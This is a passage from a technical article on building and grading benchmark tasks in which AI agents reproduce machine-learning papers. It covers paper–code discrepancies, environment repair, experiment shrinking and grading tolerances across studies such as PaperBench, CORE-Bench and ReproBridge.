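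Kon and colleagues give no example of a setting taken from the wrong experiment, but their method could allow this error. Suppose the invented paper's loss was tested on two image collections, with a learning rate of 0.1 for the first and 0.01 for the second. The pipeline stores context as it goes, so the first learning rate could end up in the task about the second collection. An agent that followed the instructions would then train the classifier badly, report a smaller gain and lose marks for the builder's mistake. Querying the whole paper again might correct the setting, but it might also bring in a different setting from an unrelated appendix.

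Scripts can also run correctly but belong to a different result. A task that Kon and colleagues publish in full comes close to this. They attribute it to the paper on Zipformer, a speech recognition model whose code is in a large collection of speech projects. The task is to train a small network of an older kind on recordings of a person saying "yes" or "no", using a tutorial-sized project from the same collection that has nothing to do with Zipformer. Unlike the HEAL record, which gives the section of the paper that the question came from, the record for this task lists only scripts.

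The agent has to achieve a word error rate below 1%, and the reference result is 0.42%, or about one mistake in 240 words. The scripts work and the number is plausible, so running them would reveal no problem. The expected result is formatted like a program's log, which suggests that it came from the repository and not from the paper. The task is a reasonable coding exercise with a clear target, but it doesn't measure whether an agent can reproduce or test the paper's findings. A count of tasks per paper still includes it.

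The conclusion can also go beyond the code. According to the HEAL record, the system keeps its state-of-the-art performance because of three design features. Supporting that claim requires comparing the system with others and testing it with each feature removed. The 14 requirements describe a script that measures one model at several error levels, and they include neither the comparison nor the tests. The pipeline took the conclusion from the paper's prose and the requirements from one script, and the two don't cover the same experiment. An agent could meet every requirement without producing the evidence needed to support the conclusion the grader expects.

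Kon and colleagues do not report how often these errors occurred or how many remained after they improved the pipeline. The HEAL and speech tasks are not a random sample, so we can't estimate the error rate for the other 459 tasks from them. But they are the examples Kon and colleagues chose to print in full, and both have flaws that a successful run of the code would not expose.

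## Recovering details the paper leaves out, and deciding when paper and code disagree

The instructions for the HEAL task left out how the position and rotation errors were paired. Papers have many gaps of this kind because authors write for colleagues who know the field, often under a page limit, and omit details that a working program needs. A task builder has to find those details, decide which ones to give the agent, and choose a ground truth when the code contradicts the text.

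### What goes missing

The appendix of the invented loss-function paper covers the main training settings, but a programmer repeating the experiment would still have to guess many other details.

| Missing detail | Example from the invented paper | Where a builder can look |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameters (settings chosen before training) | How the learning rate falls as training goes on | Appendix, configuration files, the command in the README |
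| Preprocessing | Whether the script crops and flips the images at random | Data-loading code, code from earlier papers that used the same images |
| Stopping rule | Whether 83.0% comes from the last pass or the best one | Training script, saved logs, the authors |
| Random seeds | The numbers that fix the random choices in each of the five runs | Scripts that launch the runs, the authors |
| Conventions | How to set the network's initial weights | Code from cited papers, common practice in the field |

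Without the seeds, an agent can't repeat the paper's five runs exactly, but its own average should come out close. A missing stopping rule can matter more. If the paper reports the best result from testing the classifier after every pass, an agent that reports the result from the last pass will probably get a lower number with the same method.

In *AUTOREPRODUCE*, Zhao, Sang and colleagues (2025) had people compare agents' code with reference versions for 13 papers. The agents reproduced the overall architecture well but often chose different values for stride and padding, which control how a filter moves across an image. Many of the papers also left out training settings, particularly how the learning rate falls during training, which made their results hard to match.

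Configuration files contain many of these values, and Kon and colleagues' pipeline searches them as well as the appendix. But a default value in the code may not be the one used for the published result, because authors can override it in the command that starts a run.

### Borrowing from related papers

When a paper and its repository leave a detail unclear, a researcher may look at the code of earlier work that the paper builds on. Zhao and colleagues automated this step, which they call "paper lineage", in a system named AutoReproduce. The system picks three of the paper's references, giving priority to methods in the paper's main comparison. It downloads those references and any repositories they link to, extracts the relevant files, and pairs each set of files with a summary of the paper it came from. It then uses these pairs as examples while writing and debugging the new code.

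To measure success, they cleaned up and reran the official code for each of the 13 papers, and compared the agent's result with that rerun:

gap = |*P*ref − *P*agent| / max(*P*ref, *P*agent).

Here *P*ref is the score from the official code and *P*agent is the score from the agent's code. Code that does not run counts as a gap of 100%. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the average gap was 31.6%. It rose to 39.6% without the related papers and to 88.8% without debugging and refinement. The last two figures come from one run per paper, so the eight-point benefit of the related papers is uncertain. The benefit of debugging and refinement is too large to be due to chance, although much of it comes from getting programs to run at all.

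### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, extend this idea in a system called PaperRepro. They take the term "tacit knowledge" and three categories of it from Harry Collins, who studied how scientists reproduce each other's work. Relational knowledge is what authors omit because they expect readers to know the related papers. Somatic knowledge is skill gained through practice, such as recognising from a training log that something is wrong. Collective knowledge consists of a research community's habits, such as its standard way of preparing data.

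They define each category by the resources an agent needs to settle a decision correctly.

| Resources | What the agent has | What it can now recover |
|---|---|---|
| *R*0 | The paper | Whatever the authors stated clearly enough |
| *R*1 | *R*0, plus the cited papers and their code | Relational knowledge |
| *R*2 | *R*1, plus errors, logs and scores from running its own code | Somatic knowledge |
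| *R*3 | *R*2, plus papers, code and run results from a wider group with shared practices | Collective knowledge |

The paper's tacit knowledge consists of every decision the agent can settle correctly with resources *R*3 but not with *R*0. A decision is relational if the agent can settle it with *R*1 but not with *R*0, and the other two categories are defined the same way for the steps from *R*1 to *R*2 and from *R*2 to *R*3. If the code of a cited paper shows how to set the classifier's initial weights, that detail is relational. If the agent learns only from failed runs that it must lower the learning rate, that detail is somatic.

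The definition depends on the agent, so a detail that is tacit for a weak model may be obvious to a stronger one. It also excludes decisions that nobody could recover even with *R*3, such as an arbitrary choice the authors never recorded. A builder needs the original code or help from the authors to settle those.

PaperRepro works through the three levels in order. Five language-model reviewers rank the cited papers by how useful their code would be, and the system keeps the best ones after penalizing papers on which the reviewers disagree. It then decides whether to reuse, adapt or write from scratch the code for each component of the new method. For example, it had two candidates for the component that links similar items in PGL, a recommendation method. It chose the candidate that needed no changes, which came from an earlier system, FREEDOM, and the official PGL code matches that choice.

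Next, the system runs the program and repairs it. For the collective level, it works through groups of similar papers and records patterns that recur in about half of a group and also improve results on a separate set of papers. The early entries for one recommendation task were basic engineering rules, and later ones included training tricks and advice on simplifying the design.

Li and colleagues tested PaperRepro on 40 recent papers about recommendation, time series and graph learning, with two datasets per paper. They used another 221 papers to build and tune the collective knowledge. PaperRepro's average gap to the official implementations was 10.04%, compared with 34.7% for AutoReproduce using the same model, Claude Opus 4.5. The average gap was below 10% on seven of the ten task types, but 25.4% on anomaly detection.

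On the recommendation papers, the full system had a gap of 10.8%. With one component removed at a time, the gap grew to 21.8% without the analysis of cited code, 36.9% without the collective knowledge and 49.6% without feedback from running the program. As with AutoReproduce, feedback from running the program helped more than analyzing other people's code.

A 10% gap is less impressive than it sounds for some papers. In the invented paper, even the old loss would have a gap of only 2.2%. PaperRepro's repair step also compares each run with the paper's reported results and continues until the gap is small or the budget runs out. This is reasonable for building a working reference solution, but it means the system uses the reported results to adjust the code. Two wrong settings can also offset each other and produce the right score. The experts' ratings therefore add useful evidence. The experts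 scored the code for fidelity to the method, experimental settings and completeness, and gave PaperRepro an average of 8.5 out of 10, compared with 6.2 for AutoReproduce.

The definition also assumes that extra resources never make an agent worse, but in practice they sometimes do. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) describes a library of techniques and runnable code taken from 42 related papers. The library raised one agent's average score on five PaperBench papers from 42.3% to 53.2%, on a cheaper version of the benchmark that grades the code without running it. But the effect varied widely, and a simpler agent gained 24 points on one paper and nothing on another. Neatly written code for a similar technique misled the agent when the builders left out the final relevance check. All the code in the library ran, but human reviewers judged that only about 75% of the pieces exactly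 matched the technique they were filed under.

Related code also has a more basic limitation, which is that it can only show what researchers usually do, and a paper may be worth publishing because its authors did something else. A builder who fills a gap with the usual choice should mark it as a guess until a run or an author confirms it.

### Asking the authors

To build the PaperBench tasks, Starace and colleagues first rejected papers with too little detail to replicate, then worked with one author of each remaining paper. They added the author's clarifications of ambiguous points to an addendum, a short document that the agent receives with the paper. The addendum also lists any parts that the agent doesn't have to replicate.

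Where necessary, they wrote a second addendum for the model judge alone, with reference information for grading. For the invented paper, the shared addendum might explain how the learning rate falls, while the judge's version might list the accuracy of each of the paper's five runs. Those accuracies would help the judge recognise normal variation, but they would give the agent the answer if it saw them. The separation is fair only if the judge's addendum adds no requirements, since the agent could otherwise lose marks for missing a setting that only the judge had seen.

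Asking a paper's author can recover details that no file contains, but it is hard to scale. Starace and colleagues contacted 42 authors to find 20 who would take part. An author may also have forgotten a setting by the time a builder asks. Released code doesn't always help either, since Starace and colleagues found it was often incomplete or had bugs.

### When the code does something else

Sometimes the paper includes the detail, but the code contradicts it. Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026), in *SCICOQA*, collected examples of these discrepancies to test whether language models can find them. They count a mismatch only if it changes the scientific logic, the experimental procedure or the mathematics. They exclude ordinary bugs, routine programming details such as adding a tiny number to a denominator for numerical stability, and default settings that differ from the paper's if a user can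 still select the paper's values.

One source was GitHub issues, the public questions and bug reports that users post on a repository. The other was reports by researchers who had tried to reproduce a paper, including entries in the ML Reproducibility Challenge.

| Source | Searched | Flagged by a language model | Confirmed by hand | Kept after a final check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub issues | 10,636 issues in 1,890 repositories | 232 | 59 | 42 |
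| Reproducibility reports | 171 reports | 132 | 65 | 50 |

For the final check, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro compared each reported discrepancy with the paper and the code, and a person settled any disagreement. This left 92 discrepancies from 72 papers. In 51 of them (55%), the code does something different from what the paper describes. Another 29 (32%) are paper omissions, where the code has an important component that the paper does not mention. The other 12 (13%) are code omissions, where a step in the paper is missing from the repository.

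In one paper, a network layer adjusts its input *f* using two learned quantities, σ and μ. The paper gives the output as σ × *f* + μ, but the code first passes σ and μ through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The code can therefore only shrink the input and shift it upwards by less than 1, while the paper's equation also allows the layer to enlarge the input, reverse its sign or shift it downwards. A programmer working from the equation would have no reason to add the sigmoid.

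Baumgärtner and Gurevych gave 22 models each paper with its code and asked for a list of discrepancies. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7% of the 92 known discrepancies. Both found about 60% of those from GitHub issues but only 36% of those from reproducibility reports, half of which are details in the code that the paper omits. Omissions are harder to find because a model has to search the code for anything the paper doesn't explain and decide whether it matters, rather than look up each step the paper describes. Performance also fell as the papers and repositories got longer. Newer models may do better, but a single check with any of these models would have missed more than half of the known discrepancies.

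The list of known discrepancies is also incomplete. For 20 of the papers, Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked the additional discrepancies that three models had proposed. This brought the total to 129, or more than six per paper. GPT-5 had found 51% of these, and 88% of its proposals were correct. Its true detection rate is probably lower, since the total excludes any discrepancies that both the models and the earlier reports missed.

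None of these figures measures how common discrepancies are. The 72 papers are in the collection because someone noticed a problem and wrote it down. The 20 papers with more than six each come from the same group, so they may be worse than average. Dividing the confirmed cases by the 1,890 repositories would give too low a rate, because most users never compare the code with the paper line by line. The shares of the three types also depend on the source. Differences make up 71% of the cases from GitHub, where people are often looking at the code already.

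### A broader count from bioinformatics

For *Do Papers Tell the Whole Story?*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) took recent articles from three bioinformatics journals and analysed the 44 projects with accessible Python code. Five other articles had dead links. A trained model compared each sentence about methods with the functions in the repository, and flagged the sentence if none of the ten closest functions was a convincing match. On average, it flagged 22.4% of the sentences.

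This is a rough estimate of how much of the described method has no visible counterpart in the code, not of how often the two conflict. The search also goes only from paper to code, so it can't find something like the unexplained sigmoid. When people checked ten of the projects, the model's decisions were right 79% of the time on average, but only 50% in one project. Some code flagged as missing did exist, but in the body of a script rather than in a separate function. Xu and colleagues call 22.4% conservative because they left out the dead links and sampled respected journals. But false alarms could have made it too high, since the model's error rate is about as large as the share it flagged.

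The causes they found are more useful to a task builder. They attribute 55% of the confirmed mismatches to details that the papers' authors probably considered inessential, such as training scripts or data preparation. Another 18% involved resources that the authors could not release or code in outside libraries. The remaining 27% came from mistakes during development or release. In one case, the paper describes cutting images into 256 × 256 pixel patches, but the code uses 112 × 112. In another, the code lacked half of a two-part loss function, and the authors confirmed they had uploaded an old version by mistake.

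### Choosing what counts as correct

Suppose the new loss has no upper limit in the invented paper's equation, but the released code caps it for each image. The classifier reaches 83.0% accuracy with the cap and 82.0% without it. The grader inspects the loss function and accepts any accuracy within half a point of the reference.

If the builder follows the text, the correct loss has no cap. An agent that implements it perfectly will reach 82.0% and fail the accuracy check, because the published 83.0% came from different code. The builder could lower the reference to 82.0%, but then an agent that inferred the cap from related work and reproduced the published result would fail both checks. PaperBench's judge is instructed to treat the paper as the ground truth, so its addenda have to deal with conflicts like this.

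If the builder follows the code, the agent that implemented the equation fails both checks despite following the paper. Zhao and colleagues found that comparing submissions directly with reference code skewed the scores, because the code contained settings the paper never mentioned. The scores came closer to human ratings when they gave the model judge both the paper's main points and the reference code.

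Accepting both versions is fairer when there is only one conflict and the builder has run both, but it soon becomes impractical as conflicts are added. Six independent conflicts with two options each would allow 2⁶ = 64 versions of the experiment. A grader that accepts only the all-text and all-code versions would reject an agent that followed the text on five points and the code on the sixth, even though every choice had support. Widening the tolerance doesn't solve this either, because a range from 81.5% to 83.5% would cover both versions of the invented loss, but a slightly lucky run with the old loss, which averages 81.2%, could also pass.

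Dropping a task when the paper and code disagree avoids marking anyone wrong, but it gives no credit to an agent that could have spotted the conflict and settled it by experiment. The remaining benchmark is made up of unusually well-documented papers and those with conflicts that the builder failed to notice.

For most replication tasks, a better solution is to find out which version produced the published number and tell the agent. If the released code reaches 83.0% with the cap and 82.0% without it, mentioning the cap in the instructions removes the conflict. But the code shouldn't automatically take precedence over the paper. In the bioinformatics project with the missing half of a loss function, following the repository would have made an uploading mistake the ground truth. These conflicts matter less for improvement tasks, which don't require the paper's method.

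### How much to tell the agent

A builder could avoid most of these disputes by supplying every setting and step, but the agent would then be transcribing the experiment instead of working it out. The HEAL instructions come close to this level of detail. Access to related code has a similar effect. In PaperRepro's first drafts, more than 70% of the code for recommendation and time-series papers was reused or adapted from earlier projects. Reusing code is sensible engineering, but it makes a high score weaker evidence that an agent can turn a description into a program.

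What to disclose depends on what the task should measure, and the levels in Li and colleagues' definition are a useful guide. If the agent may browse the web, the builder can leave out a convention that appears in the code of several cited papers, because finding it is part of the task. If the agent has time for repeated runs, it can find a suitable learning rate itself. An arbitrary choice, such as reporting the best pass rather than the last, should go in the instructions, because even a skilled agent could not work it out.

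Whether to give the agent a missing detail can depend on the available computing time. Finding how the learning rate should fall might take 20 training runs, and an agent with time for only two would be guessing. The builder can test whether a doubtful detail matters by changing it and rerunning the reference solution. If the accuracy stays within the tolerance, the agent doesn't need the detail and the grader shouldn't require it.

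## Getting the code to run and checking that it gives the paper's result

After filling in the missing details, a builder has to get the experiment to run. A script can finish without an error message even if it loaded no data or measured the wrong thing. Builders therefore check the code in stages, each of which can expose faults that the previous one can't.

### Five levels of validation

| Check | What a pass shows | What can still be wrong |
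|---|---|---|
| The software installs | The packages are compatible with each other | The code may crash when it runs |
| The script finishes | Nothing stopped the program | The program may have skipped a step |
| It writes the expected kind of output | The grader has a number to read | The number may come from the wrong data or settings |
| The output matches the paper | The code gives the published result on this machine | The result may depend on something only this machine has |
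| It still matches on a clean machine | The files and instructions are complete | The code may still differ from the method in the paper |

Research code often passes one of these checks and fails the next. The examples below come from 36 papers accepted by the ICML conference in 2026, whose code Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) repaired and tested for *ReproBridge*. (They are a different team from the builders of RSI-Forge.)

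The code for POET-X, which trains language models with less memory, works until the last step of its evaluation. It processes the data in batches, and if the final batch is smaller than the rest, it passes that batch on in a format the evaluation code can't read. A quick test on a few full batches would not reveal the fault.

A script can also exit normally after failing to load its data. For SCIQL, a reinforcement-learning method, no data loads because the data files refer to a Python package by an old name. The loading code catches the error and continues, so the script still writes a plausible results file.

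The code for the paper *Effective Model Pruning* produces output in the right format but with the wrong value. It is written to read test images from one folder per class, but the images are all in a single folder, so it labels all 10,000 as the same class. The evaluation then gives a loss of 8.898, while the paper reports 2.303. After ReproBridge's agents sorted the images into their true classes, the loss was 2.288.

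A result that matches on one computer may not match on another. One of the 36 papers reports how many useful samples its method draws per second, which depends on how busy the machine is. Code may also rely on files that only the builder has. Lu and colleagues automatically reject any Scientist World task whose code refers to the builders' shared folders or imports a file missing from the repository. Wang, Meng and colleagues have an agent follow the instructions in a fresh terminal session and run a part of the experiment that needs little compute. This shows that the instructions are complete, but not that the full experiment would give the same number.

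Wang, Meng and colleagues had five people try to reproduce each of 1,463 results from the papers' main tables using the released code. Each person worked on a separate server and could use coding agents. In 70.3% of cases, the published number was consistent with the five new ones, allowing for variation between runs. In 12.5% the code ran but gave a different result, and in 12.7% missing files, incompatible packages or bugs prevented a run. The remaining 4.4% needed too much computing power or access to restricted resources. A builder who accepted every completed run would therefore have used a wrong reference for 183 of 1,212 results (15%). The rate is probably higher for ordinary papers, because the papers in this study had all received a distinction at ICML and had usable code.

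Some pipelines check that a task runs but not that it reproduces a published result. *ML-AutoResearch* (Cai, Saeidi and Behl, 2026) accepts a task once an agent's run ends without an error and returns a finite score. Its tasks are synthetic, so there is no published result to match. Of 914 candidate tasks, 555 passed, but GPT-5 never produced a valid solution to 72 of those in up to 256 attempts. Some of the 72 may be hard rather than broken, but a finite score isn't enough to tell which.

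Even code that passes all five checks may not do what the paper describes. When agents compared the 36 papers with their code, they recorded 238 contradictions affecting 669 tasks. In one, the code squares a distance that the paper leaves unsquared. Humans have not confirmed these contradictions, and many may have little effect on the scores.

### Common failures and their repair

*SUPER* (2024) was an early test of whether agents could set up research code. Its hardest set has 45 tasks, each from a different repository for language research, and half of the repositories have 14 or fewer stars on GitHub. An agent had to install the software, often adapt the code to a new dataset, run it and report the scores. The best agent, which used GPT-4o, solved 16.3% of the tasks. It solved 46.1% of 152 smaller problems taken from the same tasks, such as resolving a single package conflict. The agents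 were better at fixing a specific error than at exploring a repository to learn how it worked.

*AstaBench* (2025), a collection of tests for scientific agents that includes these 45 tasks, attributes their difficulty to poor documentation and unpredictable errors. An agent can often plan the main steps but can't predict the next error. Ai2, the research institute that developed both, still uses the tasks and gives agents no hints or credit for intermediate steps. GPT-4o's score is too old to indicate what current agents can do.

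The most common faults have standard repairs, but each repair can also change the experiment.

| Fault | Usual repair | When the repair changes the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The authors did not list exact package versions | Install versions from the time of the code's release, and record them | A newer version has different default settings |
| A download link is dead | Find another copy and confirm that it is identical | The copy has different examples or a different test set |
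| A checkpoint (a file of trained model weights) is missing | Train the model again | The task was to evaluate the authors' own model |
| The code contains a folder path from the authors' computer | Replace the path with a setting | The new folder lacks some of the data, and the code carries on without it |
| The code was written for different hardware | Compile it again for the new processor | The builder reduces the batch size or numerical precision so that the model fits |

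These faults can also appear after a task is finished. CORE-Bench, for example, lost a task to a dead link. Keeping a copy of the data prevents this, if the licence allows it.

A good test of a repair is whether it would have given the authors the same number on their own machine. The repair for WBMM, a method for image-recognition networks, passes this test. On Nvidia's H100 processor, one agent failed to install a library that WBMM needs. ReproBridge's agents found compatible versions and compiled the library for the H100. A new agent then followed their instructions and, without changing the paper's code, obtained detection scores of 51.61 and 52.78, compared with 51.6 and 52.8 in the paper.

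Repairing only part of the released code is riskier, because it can combine an architecture from one version with settings from another, and the authors may never have tested that combination. HELIX fills in missing values in time series, and its released code has a different architecture from the paper's. An agent restored the published architecture but kept the released code's batch size and learning rate, and its average error on one dataset was 0.153. ReproBridge's agents found another version in the repository's history that matched the paper's architecture. They used that version's settings, and the error fell to 0.130, within the range of the five human runs.

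Wang, Meng and colleagues therefore required the five people to keep the intended experiment and record every change with a reason. They were not allowed to evaluate an already trained model when the task was to train one, or to adjust a valid run until it approached the published score. *SUPER* paid experts to solve its tasks and had them submit the exact versions of the repository and every package. The experts also reported any choice the instructions had left open, and the builders added those choices to the task.

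### How NatureGym builds and tests an environment

NatureGym, the pipeline that produced *NatureBench*, starts from a shared base image, a ready-made container with the main scientific and machine-learning libraries. Each task's Dockerfile adds whatever else the task needs. The pipeline builds a container from scratch only when a task can't use the base image, for example because it requires a different version of Python.

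When a build fails, an agent first separates the original fault from the errors it caused. It then tries the least disruptive repair, choosing a package version that works with the base image. If that fails, it adds a missing package or setting, then tries a similar package and rewrites the affected code, and finally removes packages the task can do without. It never replaces a package in the base image.

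The pipeline also runs 36 automated checks on each task to confirm that the files are complete, the parts agree with each other, nothing reveals the paper's method or answers, the task follows the design rules, and everything works when run. To test that everything works, a simple baseline program follows the task's instructions from start to finish and sends its results to the grader. For the invented loss-function paper, the baseline might label every image as the most common class, and a score of 95% would suggest that the grader is faulty. The pipeline then submits the correct answers, which should score almost perfectly, and badly formatted files, which the grader must reject without scoring.

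If a check fails, an agent makes the smallest repair it can. The pipeline then repeats the relevant checks, because a repair may cause a new fault. If the problem persists, a person takes over.

These checks mainly test whether the task works, rather than whether the paper's method can reach its published score. About 160 tasks passed, but trial runs exposed faults that the checks missed. In some tasks the input revealed the answer, and in others a simple formula gave it exactly. The builders dropped about 70 tasks, 45 of them after giving two agents the original papers and asking them to reproduce the methods.

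On the 90 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 came within 5% of the published score, or beat it, on 30, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so on 21. Both succeeded on 16, where 90% of their scores were within about 3% of the paper's. These runs therefore support 35 of the 90 published scores. The builders attribute the failures on the other 55 tasks to the agents' limitations and the fixed computing budget. They may be right, but nobody has shown that the papers' methods reach their published scores in those tasks' environments.

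### Raw code and refined code

The main experiment in *ReproBridge*, published in November 2026, measured how much agents gain when someone has already repaired the code and written instructions for using it. Wang, Meng and colleagues began with 742 ICML papers, of which 241 had code and were not purely theoretical. They picked 50 of these at random and dropped 14 because of missing materials, high computing costs or reliance on closed models. Five people reproduced results from the remaining 36 papers, and each reproduced result became a task, for a total of 1,029.

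Agents running on Claude Opus 5 then turned each repository into a refined package. They fixed bugs in the code and added missing pieces. They wrote a setup script that installs compatible software and fetches the data, and launchers, which are short scripts that each run one experiment and collect its result. They also wrote a guide that explains the settings, the known problems and the reasons for each change. The agents had to decide how to measure each result before running anything, and they never saw the five people's numbers.

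Some packages needed a lot of new code. FlashOptim's released code includes its memory-saving training methods but not the program that trains and tests GPT-2 with them, so the agents added 6,346 lines.

Four models then attempted every task in fresh sessions, once with the raw code and once with the refined package. They had eight H100 processors and up to 24 hours per paper. An attempt succeeded if its number was consistent with the five human runs and a separate auditing agent found no invalid measurements. The table gives averages over three rounds.

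| Model | Success with raw code | Success with refined code | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.2% | 94.7% | 5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.5% | 93.3% | 16.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3% | 91.6% | 19.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.6% | 90.8% | 23.2 |
| Average | 76.4% | 92.6% | 16.2 |

These rates cover only results that people could reproduce, so they would be lower for a random selection of published results. They still show that current agents can usually get research code running.

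Installation was a smaller obstacle than getting a valid result. In the first round, 813 failed attempts became successes with the refined package. With the raw code, 210 of these had failed to run the experiment, 348 had produced a wrong number, and 255 had produced a matching number that the auditor rejected. In one case, the paper did not explain how to combine several distances, and an agent added four of them and reported 60. The guide specified an average, and the next attempt reported 15.

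Wang, Meng and colleagues also removed one part of the package at a time and tested Claude Sonnet 5 on 287 tasks from 12 papers. Its success rate was 93.0% with the full package, 87.8% without the repaired code, 88.5% without the setup script, 89.2% without the guide and 89.9% without the launchers. With the raw code, it was 73.9%. Each rate comes from a single round, so the ranking of the four parts by importance is uncertain. But the small losses suggest that the parts overlap, since an agent with a good guide, for example, can rebuild a missing launcher.

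Refinement sometimes made things worse. In the same first round, 136 attempts that succeeded with the raw code failed with the refined package, and two papers accounted for almost half of these. Some of the failures were due to chance or lack of time, but a wrong setting in a package can also affect every agent that uses it.

Each package cost about $140 in model fees. Later attempts cost about a fifth less, so the savings would cover those fees after 8 to 13 rounds with the three Claude models, excluding processor costs. A builder who trains agents on the same tasks hundreds of times would easily recover the cost.

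A refined package makes a poor reproduction test. It reduced the gap between the best and worst models from 21.6 points to 3.9, because it already included most of the work that the models differ on. Builders can use the package to establish the reference answer or as the starting point for an improvement task. To test reproduction, they can give agents the raw code instead.

### Shrinking an experiment to fit a budget

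Working code may still take too long to run. For LiME, a method for training one model on many tasks, an agent spent 83 minutes on the setup and then found that each version of the experiment would need between 7 and 92 hours. The limit for the whole paper was 24 hours. A builder can reject such a paper, raise the limit, or make the experiment smaller.

*SUPER* shortens its experiments so that no task needs a GPU or more than ten minutes of computing. The instructions may limit the agent to the first ten examples or a single training epoch. The reference answer is the number a human expert got from the same shortened run. This tests whether an agent can set up and modify the code, but a run on ten examples provides almost no evidence about the original paper's claim.

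Lu and colleagues want the smaller experiment to test the same claim. One of their source papers tests whether a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can learn without normalisation layers. These layers keep the values inside a network in a steady range. The paper used ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes of images, and the builders replaced it with ImageNet-50, a 50-class version. An agent attempting the task must raise accuracy without a larger model, more data or different pretraining.

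Builders may reduce the size of the model, the amount of data or the number of training steps, but they must keep the paper's procedure. If the paper trains a model from scratch, the task must too. The task must also stay hard enough to be useful. A reproduction fails if the paper's method does no better than a trivial baseline. The smaller experiment must show an effect in the same direction to support the paper's claim, but the effect can differ in size.

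This is a sensible rule, since accuracy on 50 classes isn't comparable with accuracy on 1,000. But it makes Lu and colleagues' 99% rate of matching the paper within a margin less impressive. Their automatic check is loose. A score passes if it has the same sign as the paper's, differs from it by less than a factor of two and, for measures such as accuracy, is less than 30 points away. A rebuilt classifier with 54% accuracy would pass against the invented paper's 83.0%. The rebuilt method beat the paper's baselines in 82% of environments, which is more informative because it tests the direction of the effect. The other 18% include environments with no baseline to compare against.

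Whether a smaller experiment tests the same claim depends on what the claim is about. If a paper proposes a better way to handle mislabelled images, a small collection with the same share of wrong labels may be a fair test. But a single small model can't test a claim that a method works better as models grow. A small experiment can test the normalisation paper's claim only in part. A small network that learns without normalisation layers shows that they aren't always necessary, but large networks are often harder to keep stable, so the result may not carry over to them.

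Shrinking the test set also makes small effects harder to detect. Suppose the invented paper used ImageNet's standard test, which has 50 images per class. Reducing it to 50 classes leaves 2,500 images instead of 50,000. The standard error of an accuracy *p* measured on *n* images is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

At accuracies near 83%, the difference in accuracy between two classifiers has a standard error of about 0.24 points on the full test set and 1.1 points on the smaller one, if their mistakes are independent. The 1.8-point gain would be clear on the full set but could easily be due to chance on the smaller one. The builder could keep more test images per class, since evaluating them takes little compute compared with training.

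A builder can also run the old and new methods at two reduced sizes. If the new method's gain is similar at both, the smaller version is probably a fair substitute for the full experiment. If the gain shrinks as the experiment grows, the task may reward methods that help only small models.

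## Grading against numbers and tests

Once the reference code runs reliably, the builder can use its output as an answer key. The simplest graders compare the agent's number with a stored one. Others insert the agent's code into the paper's repository and check whether it gives the same output as the original code. Both kinds take few resources to run and always give the same submission the same grade, but the builder has to decide beforehand how far a correct answer may differ from the reference.

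### Where the reference comes from

A builder can copy the reference number from the paper or get it by rerunning the code. For CORE-Bench, Siegel and colleagues ran the code for each of 90 papers three times and wrote 181 questions about the output. Some answers are numbers, such as a neural network's test accuracy, and others are labels on a plot. An agent passes a task only if it answers every question about that paper correctly, and each task has at least one question that the agent can't answer by guessing.

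Rerunning the paper's code to get the expected answer suits reproduction tasks, because the agent runs the same code and should get the same result even if the paper contains a misprint. But a pass doesn't show that the paper is right. Rerunning also limits the builder to papers whose code they can run. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) criticises CORE-Bench for drawing on CodeOcean, where the projects are already known to reproduce.

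In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) checked reproduced results against published numbers in a small study. Five of them tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 papers, sometimes with an agent's help. They rounded each new result to the number of decimal places in the paper, since a printed 83.0% can stand for anything from 82.95% to 83.05%. If the result still differed from the published number, they ran the code twice more and allowed for the variation between runs. At least one attempt matched the published number for 18 of the 20 papers. This rate is high, but half of the papers had won awards and all of them had code and data available.

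Results can vary because of random seeds, library versions or the order in which a processor adds numbers. Siegel and colleagues rejected code whose results varied too much. One program estimated a probability as 0.42 on the first run and 0.78 on the second. After this filtering, the answers to only 17 of the 181 questions changed between runs.

### Three rules for the tolerance

For each number, the CORE-Bench grader accepts any answer inside a 95% prediction interval. This is the range in which one more run of the same code should fall 95% of the time. The usual formula, which Nadgir and colleagues also publish as code, is

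*m* ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n*).

Here *n* is the number of runs, and *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of their results. The multiplier *t* allows for the uncertainty in *s* and is 4.303 for three runs.

Suppose three runs of a classifier give accuracies of 0.812, 0.815 and 0.818. The mean is 0.815 and the standard deviation is 0.003, so the half-width of the interval is

4.303 × 0.003 × √(1 + 1/3) ≈ 0.015.

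The grader would accept anything from about 0.800 to 0.830. The interval is this wide mainly because three runs give a poor estimate of the true spread. Ten runs with the same standard deviation would give a half-width of only 0.007.

Chance also strongly affects the width. If the three runs had given 0.814, 0.815 and 0.816, the half-width would be 0.005, and a correct agent whose run gave 0.808 would fail. The 95% figure holds only if the runs are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, and the agent's computer adds no variation of its own.

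In their AutoExperiment benchmark, Kim and colleagues accept any number within 5% of the reference. For a reference of 0.815, the accepted range is 0.774 to 0.856. This rule needs only one reference run, but it ignores how much the result varies. It also depends on how the builder expresses the result. In the invented paper, the error rate is 18.8% for the old loss and 17.0% for the new one. The old loss passes if the grader compares accuracies, but fails if it compares error rates, because a 5% margin around 17.0% ends at 17.85%.

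A third approach is to involve the people who did the research. *ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) has 111 tasks based on 20 astrophysics papers. Most tasks were written by an author of the source paper, and the authors also submitted tolerances for the answers. In one task, the agent has to count the stars in a catalogue that meet four conditions, and the answer is 864,268. In another, it has to find the positions of three peaks in the distribution of black-hole masses, giving a median and the two ends of a 90% interval for each, and all nine numbers must be right.

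An author can set a tight tolerance for the star count and a looser one for the peaks, which depend on random samples, instead of applying one fixed percentage to both. But outsiders can't easily tell whether an author has been too strict or too generous, and the builder needs an author's help with every paper. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 20%, the highest of the seven models that Ye and colleagues tested in 2025.

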